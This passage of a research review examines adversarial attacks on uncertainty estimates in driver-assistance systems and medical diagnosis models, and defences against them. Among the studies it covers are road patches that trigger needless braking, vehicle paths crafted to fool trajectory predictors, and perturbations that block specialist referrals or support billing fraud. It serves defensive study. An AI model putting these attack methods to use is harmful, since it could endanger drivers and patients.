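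### A car that brakes when confidence drops

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, went beyond detecting attacks and changed how the car responds to them. They used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose network outputs two lane lines, a predicted path and confidence scores. The planner then averages the lines and the path, weighted by the scores.

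Confidence therefore affects the steering directly. Suppose the midpoint between the lane lines is straight ahead and the predicted path is one metre to the left. If the lane lines have 90 per cent of the weight, the car aims 0.1 metres to the left. If their weight falls to 30 per cent, it aims 0.7 metres to the left, although neither the lines nor the path has moved.

The attack in their experiments was a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt but bends the car's planned path. As the car approached the patch, confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply. Jiao and colleagues used this drop to switch the system into a different mode, which

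- runs a second network 20 times with dropout to estimate how uncertain the position of each lane line is;
- narrows the lane by one standard deviation on each side and steers within it;
- reuses the most confident output from the last seven images, which cover 0.35 seconds;
- brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

The test used a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's movement changes what its camera records next. At 20 metres per second, the car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system, enough to leave the lane, and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one.

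However, the patch was designed to change the steering, and the drop in confidence was a side effect. Jiao and colleagues did not test a patch that bends the path while keeping confidence above the threshold. Such a patch would never trigger the new mode, so the car would follow the original planner. The seven-image memory could also be exploited. If an attacker could make a single image produce wrong lane lines with very high confidence, the system would use that output over the less confident ones around it.

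### A needless stop

The same defence lets an attacker make the car brake. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a lane confidence of 0.9, and brakes at 6 m/s² whenever confidence falls below 0.5. An attacker lays a patch that lowers confidence to 0.4 but leaves the predicted lane lines correct. If confidence stays low, the car stops after 3.3 seconds and 33 metres.

A second car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 70 metres to stop, 30 before braking and 40 while braking. It has only 63 metres, so it hits the first car at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). With a reaction time of one second, it would stop just in time.

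The patch stays on the road and can affect every passing car that runs the same software, whereas an attacker has to compute a scan attack for each patient. Even if confidence recovered after one second, each car would already have slowed to 14 metres per second.

Jiao and colleagues' published procedure keeps lowering the target speed as long as confidence is low. Their text mentions a minimum speed, so they may have meant the car to slow down without stopping. They measured how far the car drifted sideways but not the risk of being hit from behind.

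As with the hospital's review rule, adversarial training would help only if it kept the attacker from pushing confidence below the threshold. If it made the network under-confident, with a normal confidence of 0.6, the attacker could trigger the brakes by lowering confidence by just over 0.1. Engineers could lower the threshold to compensate, but the car would then respond later to real problems.

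An attacker might also raise the uncertainty of planners that go straight from sensor data to a path. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 highest uncertainty values in a simulated driving test. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them. The other 17 had no visible cause, and the car either slowed down or was about to move off. A spike caused by an attacker might be hard to tell from those 17.

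### Paths instead of pixels

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of nearby vehicles and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. Someone can attack it by driving one of those vehicles along a carefully chosen path, which must be physically possible and should look like normal driving.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned these conditions into numerical limits on the attack. Each position had to stay within one metre of the vehicle's original path, and speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in real traffic data. An attacker who knew the model used projected gradient descent, and one who could only query it used a gradient-free search. The two methods worked about equally well, probably because a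 path has far fewer values to adjust than an image.

Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the attack increased the average prediction error by 167 per cent. In 62 per cent of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane. The effect was harder to sustain, and on one dataset that share fell from 54 per cent for a single forecast to 22 per cent when the attack had to last three seconds.

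In one case, the attacker's vehicle drove almost straight ahead, deviating by at most half a metre. The model forecast that it would move into the other car's lane, and the planner braked at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack in a simulator on Apollo 6.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) demonstrates the opposite error, generating paths that end in a collision while the model forecasts a safe one. *DTP-Attack* (2026) needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the model's internals.

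These attacks target the forecast position, not its uncertainty. Some predictors output several possible paths with probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable one. Their results therefore don't show whether the planner could have used the probabilities to detect that the forecast was unreliable.

An attack on the uncertainty could be just as harmful. Suppose a planner wants at most a 5 per cent chance that a neighbouring car comes closer than the safety margin allows. If the error in the car's forecast position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ metres, the planner needs a margin of 1.64σ metres.

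| | Estimated σ | True σ | Margin | Chance that the margin is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.33 m | 5% |
| Under-confidence attack | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | 1.64 m | almost 0 |
| Over-confidence attack | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.33 m | 37% |

Two 1.7-metre-wide cars centred in adjacent 3.7-metre lanes have two metres between them. The under-confidence attack increases the position uncertainty enough to cover most of this gap, so the planner may refuse to pass. Unlike entropy, σ has no upper limit, so we cannot express an uncertainty span for positions as a share of a maximum.

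The theory of adversarial training needs a different loss here. A common one for a predicted position μ, which Jiao and colleagues used for lane lines, is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true position. If an attacker can move μ by β away from the truth but cannot change σ, the loss is lowest when

σ² = average of (|y − μ| + β)²

With normal errors of 0.2 metres and β = 0.3 metres, σ rises from 0.2 to 0.48 metres, and the margin would grow from 0.33 to 0.78 metres. Adversarial training would thus make the predictor more cautious, as it does with classifiers. This calculation does not cover an attacker who can also change σ. In the 2025 Bayesian study of models that predict numbers, adversarial training did worse than no defence under most attacks.

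Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it is resource-intensive and generalises poorly to other attack goals. Instead, they added random perturbations to the training data and smoothed the paths. This reduced the error under attack by 26 per cent but raised the error in normal traffic by 11 per cent.

### Detectors and combined sensors

Object detectors usually estimate uncertainty with MC-dropout, deep ensembles or a normal distribution over each bounding box's position, as *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains. Most published attacks on these detectors try to make them miss real objects or detect ones that aren't there, and direct attacks on the uncertainty estimates appear to be rare.

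*AdROD* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble as a defence. When a printed patch hides an object, the detector often still produces a box for it, but with a confidence too low to count as a detection. In the experiments, the ensemble members tended to disagree more about these boxes than about ordinary false detections. The system therefore keeps a limited number of low-confidence boxes, choosing those with the most disagreement, which recovers hidden objects without accepting every doubtful box. But an attacker who lowered the confidence equally in all members would also remove the disagreement, and in 2023 experiments on image classifiers, Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were especially easy to push into agreement.

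Most self-driving cars combine several sensors, which makes an attack harder if the attacker can reach only one. The benefit depends on how the system weights the sensors. Suppose radar places a car 30 metres ahead with a standard deviation of one metre, while an attacked camera places it at 50 metres with a standard deviation of two. If the system weights each sensor by 1/σ², the combined estimate is 34 metres. If the attacker also lowers the camera's estimated standard deviation to 0.5 metres, the combined estimate becomes 46 metres. A check for large disagreements between sensors would catch this example, but might miss a smaller error.

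### From the sensor to the brakes

In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle. The error must persist as the system combines sensor data, tracks objects over time and plans. Their main example is a LiDAR attack that creates a ghost vehicle ahead. Modern sensors make it difficult to place the ghost within five metres, close enough to cause immediate hard braking. A moving ghost at medium range is more practical, because the prediction stage may forecast that it will cross the car's path. The attacker must produce a false signal in every frame, although tracking can fill in some gaps.

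The same limits apply to attacks on uncertainty. A one-frame drop in confidence may have no effect if the system averages over time, and a patch may work at one distance but not another. *AdROD* uses such interruptions to decide when to run its full ensemble. These obstacles make attacks on the road harder than the pixel budgets suggest, but they come from the surrounding system, not from adversarial training.

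The survey leaves out vehicles controlled by foundation models or by a single end-to-end network. Vision-language models are a particular concern, because small pixel changes reversed their confidence scores in the question-answering experiments described earlier. Those experiments cannot show whether such changes would survive on a moving car and affect its driving.

The safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms are not good enough, as with the stop sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risks but does not prescribe particular technical solutions, so a manufacturer has to recognise for itself that an attacker might target the uncertainty estimate, and decide how to test for it.

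## What happens to uncertainty estimates under attack in medical diagnosis?

Clinics can refer doubtful cases to specialists, but specialists have limited time, so the uncertainty estimate has to identify the cases most likely to be misdiagnosed.

### Sending doubtful scans to a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner et al., 2022) builds a benchmark from about 88,700 retinal photographs from the United States, each graded by medical experts from 0 (no disease) to 4. The model has to decide whether a photograph shows grade 2 or worse, the point at which international guidelines call for referral to an ophthalmologist.

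The scoring uses selective prediction. The photographs the model is most uncertain about go to a specialist, and the score is the model's accuracy on the rest. The share sent to the specialist is called the referral rate. Repeating this for every referral rate shows how much accuracy each extra hour of a specialist's time would add. Band and colleagues also tested the models on photographs from India, taken of different patients with different cameras.

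| Model and photographs | Accuracy, none referred | Half referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, United States | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| MC-dropout, United States | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Single network, India | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| MC-dropout, India | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |

On the American photographs, referring half the cases to a specialist cut the error rate of MC-dropout from 9.1 to 2.6 per cent. On the Indian ones, it cut the rate only from 13.2 to 11.9 per cent. Referral helped some other methods more on the Indian photographs. For example, it cut the error rate from 13.0 to 6.3 per cent for an ensemble of networks trained with variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, although this was one of the weaker methods on the American photographs. None of these results involved an attacker, so a clinic whose referrals stop catching errors cannot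 conclude that someone is tampering with its scans. A new camera could have the same effect.

An attacker can make uncertainty estimates worse than random. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on ImageNet classifiers almost reversed the uncertainty ranking. Band and colleagues describe random uncertainty as the worst case because it doesn't help a clinic choose whom to refer, but a nearly reversed ranking would send the specialist the cases that least need one.

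### A thousand scans and 200 reviews

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 192 have sight-threatening disease, the same share as in the benchmark's American test set. The model misses 40 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 91 per cent. A specialist can review 200 scans and reads them all correctly. Without an attack, the 200 most uncertain scans include 22 of the missed cases and 28 of the false alarms, which leaves 18 people with undetected disease.

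Suppose an attacker can move any scan to either end of the uncertainty ranking without changing its label. The effect depends on whether the clinic reviews a fixed number of scans or every scan above a fixed uncertainty threshold.

| Attack | Fixed number: reviews | Fixed number: missed disease | Fixed threshold: reviews | Fixed threshold: missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 18 | 200 | 18 |
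| Over-confidence, on every scan labelled healthy | 200 | 40 | 88 | 40 |
| Under-confidence, on 200 clear healthy scans | 200 | 40 | 400 | 18 |

The over-confidence attack requires knowing only the model's labels, not the true ones. All 40 missed cases are labelled "healthy", so lowering the uncertainty of every scan with that label removes the missed cases from the queue. If the uncertainty threshold is fixed, the queue shrinks to the 88 doubtful scans labelled as diseased. If the number of reviews is fixed, the specialist reviews 200 of the 202 scans labelled as diseased and corrects nearly all the false alarms, so the review may even appear to be working well.

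If the clinic uses a threshold and the specialist can handle 400 scans, the under-confidence attack only wastes time. If the number of reviews is fixed, the 200 healthy scans fill every slot, and the specialist doesn't see any of the 22 missed cases they would have caught. Raising the uncertainty of healthy people's scans then harms sick patients as much as lowering the uncertainty of the sick patients' own scans.

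Referring scans above an uncertainty threshold at least makes the attack visible, because the review queue suddenly doubles or halves. A clinic that reviews a fixed number of scans could get the same warning by counting all scans above a reference uncertainty level each day.

Adversarial training could help by limiting how far an attacker can move a scan in the ranking. If the attacker could raise only the scans ranked 201st to 300th into the top 200, the attack would displace at most 100 scans, and these would be the least uncertain in the queue. How many missed cases this prevented would depend on whether the robust model ranked those cases near the top before the attack.

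### Who would do this?

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, summarise an argument by Finlayson and colleagues that medical fraud is one motive for attacking diagnostic models. Some clinicians and institutions already choose unnecessary diagnoses to increase their income, a practice known as upcoding. Insurers respond by setting standards of proof, and will probably want guarantees about the algorithm when AI is involved. But malware could intercept a scan on its way to the model and add a perturbation that produces a profitable diagnosis, without changing the model.

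Confidence would matter to such a scheme if an insurer automatically paid for high-confidence diagnoses and questioned the rest. An over-confidence attack could get a doubtful diagnosis paid for without question, and an under-confidence attack could justify billing for a second reading.

An attacker might prefer to delay diagnoses rather than change them. Ledda and colleagues imagine a system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's clinical data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker without the medical knowledge to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones could still raise the uncertainty for every patient.

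One could object that such attacks are unlikely in hospitals. An attacker who can alter scans inside a hospital's network could also edit the reports or lock the files, which takes less skill. Many of the attacks also require full knowledge of the model.

This objection is stronger against sabotage than against fraud. A fraudster may have legitimate access to the scans and wants the records to look normal. Editing a report can make it contradict the scan, whereas perturbing the scan leads to a diagnosis that agrees with it. Wiedeman and Wang add that even trained readers would find such fraud hard to detect, because the correct reading of a medical signal is often ambiguous.

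They also argue that the weakness matters even without an attacker, because it shows that a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to a doctor, and a change in recording conditions could accidentally disturb those patterns. The results for India show that uncertainty estimates can fail this way. But ordinary changes seldom resemble the worst perturbation an attacker could find, and the next experiment shows that random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size. None of these works documents a real attack on a hospital's uncertainty estimate.

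### One pattern for every scan

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) showed in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* that a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can work on most images. An attacker who uses one doesn't need time and computing power inside the hospital to compute a new perturbation for each scan. They built the pattern by going through the training images one at a time and adding a small adversarial step for each, while keeping the total within a size limit. The table shows results for Inception V3, a network common in medical imaging research.

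| Images | Classes | Largest change to a pixel value (scale of 0 to 255) | Labels changed by the universal pattern | Labels changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | about 9 | 90.0% | 11.8% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 4 | about 15 | 73.9% | 3.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | about 10 | 79.8% | 3.0% |

The retinal test set had four classes of equal size, so assigning every image to one class would change about 75 per cent of the labels. The pattern changed nearly that many, and in a similar test most retinal images did end up in a single class, so the pattern evidently overrode whatever the scan showed. Six other network designs were also vulnerable.

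Hirano and colleagues then tried a form of adversarial training. They retrained each network on a mixture of clean images and images carrying one of ten universal patterns, computed new patterns for the retrained network, and repeated this five times. Robustness improved in very few cases. Standard adversarial training, which uses a new perturbation for each image, is more demanding, so this result is only weak evidence against it.

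The experiment measured labels but not uncertainty. If a universal pattern could also raise entropy while keeping the label, malware could apply it to any number of scans without further computation. This would make the under-confidence attack on the clinic much more practical, so testing for such a pattern would be useful for any model used to decide referrals.

### Easy to attack, sometimes easy to catch

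Medical images may be easier to attack than ordinary photographs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, cite work by Ma and colleagues in which attacks on medical images needed smaller perturbations than attacks on natural ones. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) suggests this may be because the rich textures of living tissue draw the network's attention to details unrelated to the diagnosis.

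Ma and colleagues also found the attacked images easy to detect. According to Li and colleagues, this is because the perturbation spreads over large areas outside the lesion. But that may not hold for every kind of scan. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) attacked chest X-rays with a budget of 0.021, or about 5/255, and found the perturbation concentrated in anatomically informative regions. The classifier misdiagnosed the altered X-rays, which looked the same as the originals to the human eye.

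An attacker can also remove the telltale sign on purpose. LatAtk outlines the lesion with a segmentation network, then perturbs only the pixels inside it. To preserve local texture, its loss also penalises changes to which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself. The fact that one attack is easy to detect is therefore weak evidence that others will be.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology models that needs no training. It perturbs the image and measures how the prediction changes. The paper reports unusually high detection rates against attackers with full knowledge of the model, and claims that no attack can be adapted to the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten earlier detectors with adapted attacks, so the claim that this one resists them needs testing by people trying to break it.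 An over-confidence attack would be a good test, because it can push a scan further from the boundary between classes and may make the prediction more stable under perturbation.

Few attacks appear to specifically target uncertainty estimates for medical images. The closest test is probably by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, who tried under-confidence attacks on data that included some medical images.

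### Prediction sets for organs

*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) directly tests conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one, on medical images. It uses three collections of images, each 28 by 28 pixels. One contains 34,561 abdominal CT images of 11 organs or body parts. The target coverage was 90 per cent.

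The researchers compared an ordinary network with networks trained on images altered by one particular attack. They also changed the calibration step. If the defender knows which attack is coming, it applies that attack to the calibration images, which makes them comparable to the attacked test images again. If the defender knows only a list of possible attacks, it computes a threshold for each and uses the highest. The list consisted of a one-step gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient-free attack, a Carlini-Wagner attack and no attack.

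The table shows the average number of labels in a set for the CT images, with coverage in brackets.

| Network | Clean images, known to be clean | PGD, known | Clean images, attack unknown | PGD, attack unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.27 (90.2%) | 8.90 (90.5%) | 5.01 (99.7%) | 8.93 (90.0%) |
| Trained on PGD images | 1.24 (91.0%) | 1.43 (89.7%) | 1.24 (90.7%) | 1.57 (92.6%) |

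Calibration restored the coverage of the ordinary network, but its sets grew to almost nine of the 11 labels. If the hospital sent a radiologist every scan whose set contained more than one label, it would send nearly all of them. Even without an attack, the sets grew from 1.27 to 5.01 labels. Training on attacked images avoided most of this growth.

This suggests that adversarial training and conformal prediction may work well together, but the comparison probably favors the adversarially trained network. In most of the paper's formulas, the attacker computes the perturbation on the ordinary network, so the adversarially trained network faces an attack made for a different model.

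The paper also proves that the highest threshold preserves coverage against every attack on the list. But with one of the four scoring methods, the network trained on PGD images achieved only 79.5 per cent coverage on clean images, even though "no attack" was on the list, so the experiment must have departed from the theorem's conditions somewhere. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem gives no guarantee against attacks that the defender did not list.

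Luo and colleagues model attack and defense as a game in which the defender chooses a network and the attacker chooses the attack that makes the prediction sets largest, which is a kind of under-confidence attack. The defender's best strategy was often to use a single robust network instead of switching between several at random.

### Heart recordings and networks that disagree

Wiedeman and Wang studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They wanted an ensemble whose members disagree when an attacker has altered the recording, and measured uncertainty by that disagreement:

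I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Like the variance, I is zero if two networks both give a rhythm disorder a probability of 0.5. If they give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, I is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile features, so one perturbation can fool them all. The first remedy, decorrelation, adds a penalty of approximately −ln(1 − R²) to the training loss, where R² is the share of variation in one network's features that a linear formula can predict from another's. The penalty is 2.3 when R² is 0.9 and zero when the features are unrelated. The second remedy, Fourier partitioning, filters the recording so that each network receives different frequencies. Neither remedy requires adversarial examples. Decorrelation added only about ten minutes to almost six hours of training per network.

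The main measure was uncertainty accuracy, the share of cases that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds. The table shows results for single-channel recordings in four classes under a medium-strength PGD attack.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Uncertainty accuracy, clean | Uncertainty accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 81.7% | 17.5% |
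| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 53.3% | 78.0% | 57.2% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 5.6% | 81.1% | 67.7% |

The adversarially trained ensemble still classifies about half the attacked recordings correctly. The decorrelated ensemble gets nearly all of them wrong but usually gives them high uncertainty. A cardiologist can handle the resulting warnings if an attacker alters only a few recordings. If the attacker alters most of them, there are too many warnings to handle, and the adversarially trained ensemble is more useful because it is more accurate.

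On 12-channel recordings with nine classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 80.3 to 58.4 per cent, while the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble stayed at 80.3. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the drop to the size of the problem, which would need much larger networks.

They also ran a test similar to the clinic example. Half the recordings were clean, and the rest had perturbations of three strengths, the strongest being the rarest. Each ensemble diagnosed the recordings for which its uncertainty was lowest and referred the others to clinicians, who were assumed to be always right. On the 12-channel data, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble resulted in the fewest errors overall. On entirely clean data, the adversarially trained ensembles did worst.

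These attacks targeted the diagnosis. Some smoothed the perturbation to resemble natural heart signals, since ordinary PGD leaves square-edged artefacts that no heart would produce. None was designed to make the networks agree, which is easy to do with an ordinary image ensemble. Decorrelated networks might resist such an attack for longer, but nobody has tested this.

### Adversarial search as a measuring tool

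A search for the worst case can also produce an uncertainty estimate. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the network's parameters instead of the scan. For each scan, the method searches for altered networks that still fit the training data but outline the organ or tumour differently. It treats a pixel as uncertain if a small change to the parameters can flip the pixel's class.

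The search worked better when its target was a slightly enlarged or shrunken version of the original outline than when it was an empty image, a full one or an outline from another patient. The method then averages the altered networks' predictions, giving more weight to networks that fit the training data better.

The resulting uncertainty map had a correlation of 0.79 with the disagreement among seven experts who had outlined the same structures in retinal photographs. The best competing method with a clearly reported figure reached 0.59. On prostate scans with six experts, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.58 against 0.57.

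Agreement with experts is a sensible test of uncertainty that comes from ambiguous images, but it does not show how the uncertainty map would respond to an altered scan. An attacker could look for a perturbation that keeps all the plausible networks in agreement, as attackers have done to defeat dropout and ensembles. Producing the map also requires the training data and a new search for every scan, which would slow down both the hospital and the attacker.

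### Missing information is not an attack

A language model's confidence should fall when a patient's history is incomplete but stay the same when an attacker merely rewords the history, so it is important to separate the two cases.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. One experiment added increasingly strong warnings, the strongest stating that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. The other replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last column shows how often, in this second experiment, a model chose a wrong answer and stated a confidence above 80 per cent.

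| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Confidence, no warning → strongest | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
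| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

The warnings in the first experiment removed no information from the questions and hardly changed accuracy, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The result can also be read as mildly good news about attacks, because a blunt sentence casting doubt on the case lowered confidence by at most about four points. Rewordings of medical questions found by search lowered it more in Obadinma and Zhu's experiments.

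The second experiment gives better grounds for concern, particularly about the two small open models, which almost always gave high confidence to an answer that could not be right. GPT-5 rarely chose the new option, but its average confidence dropped from 81 to 69 per cent, so its confidence did reflect the problem. The new option was also slightly misleading, because the question still contained all its clinical details and only the right answer was missing.

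Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested newer models, gave them an option stating that none of the other answers was correct, and invited them in the prompt to choose it when appropriate. On questions from the same collection, the models still picked a wrong answer 25 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5 in the other study. Better models and clearer instructions could both explain the difference.

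Afrasyab also removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations. Models from other companies judged the answer unjustifiably definite in 8 per cent of replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 21 per cent from Grok 4.3, 30 per cent from GPT-5.5 and 33 per cent from the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. The true rates may be higher, because in a sample of 50 replies from all four models, the stricter of two independent clinicians found suitable caution in 52 per cent, while the AI judges found it in 66 to 84 per cent. However, many of the shortened messages could still be answered safely, and most broke off mid-word, an unusually obvious clue that text was missing.

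These studies concern information that is missing without any intent to deceive. An attacker could create the same kind of gap by deleting a symptom from the record, and a good model should then become less certain. Training a model to keep its confidence steady under every small deletion would remove that response, so adversarial training for clinical text would have to distinguish edits that change the medical facts from edits that don't.

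### What the rules measure

A diagnostic AI system can meet official standards even when its uncertainty estimates fail. Band and colleagues cite the minimum standard that Britain's National Health Service sets for automated retinopathy screening, which requires a system to detect at least 85 per cent of people with the disease and clear at least 80 per cent of those without it. Nearly all the methods in the benchmark met this standard on the Indian photographs, even though many of their uncertainty estimates had become almost useless for deciding which cases to refer. An attack that doesn't change any predicted labels would also leave both percentages unchanged.

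Cybersecurity rules address the problem more directly. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be protected, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2025 also lists such inputs among the threats to medical devices that use AI. Both descriptions fit attacks that change the diagnosis, but they fit less well when an attack changes only whether the patient is referred to a specialist. A manufacturer could therefore test thoroughly for altered diagnoses and never check whether an attacker can block referrals or overwhelm specialists with unnecessary ones.
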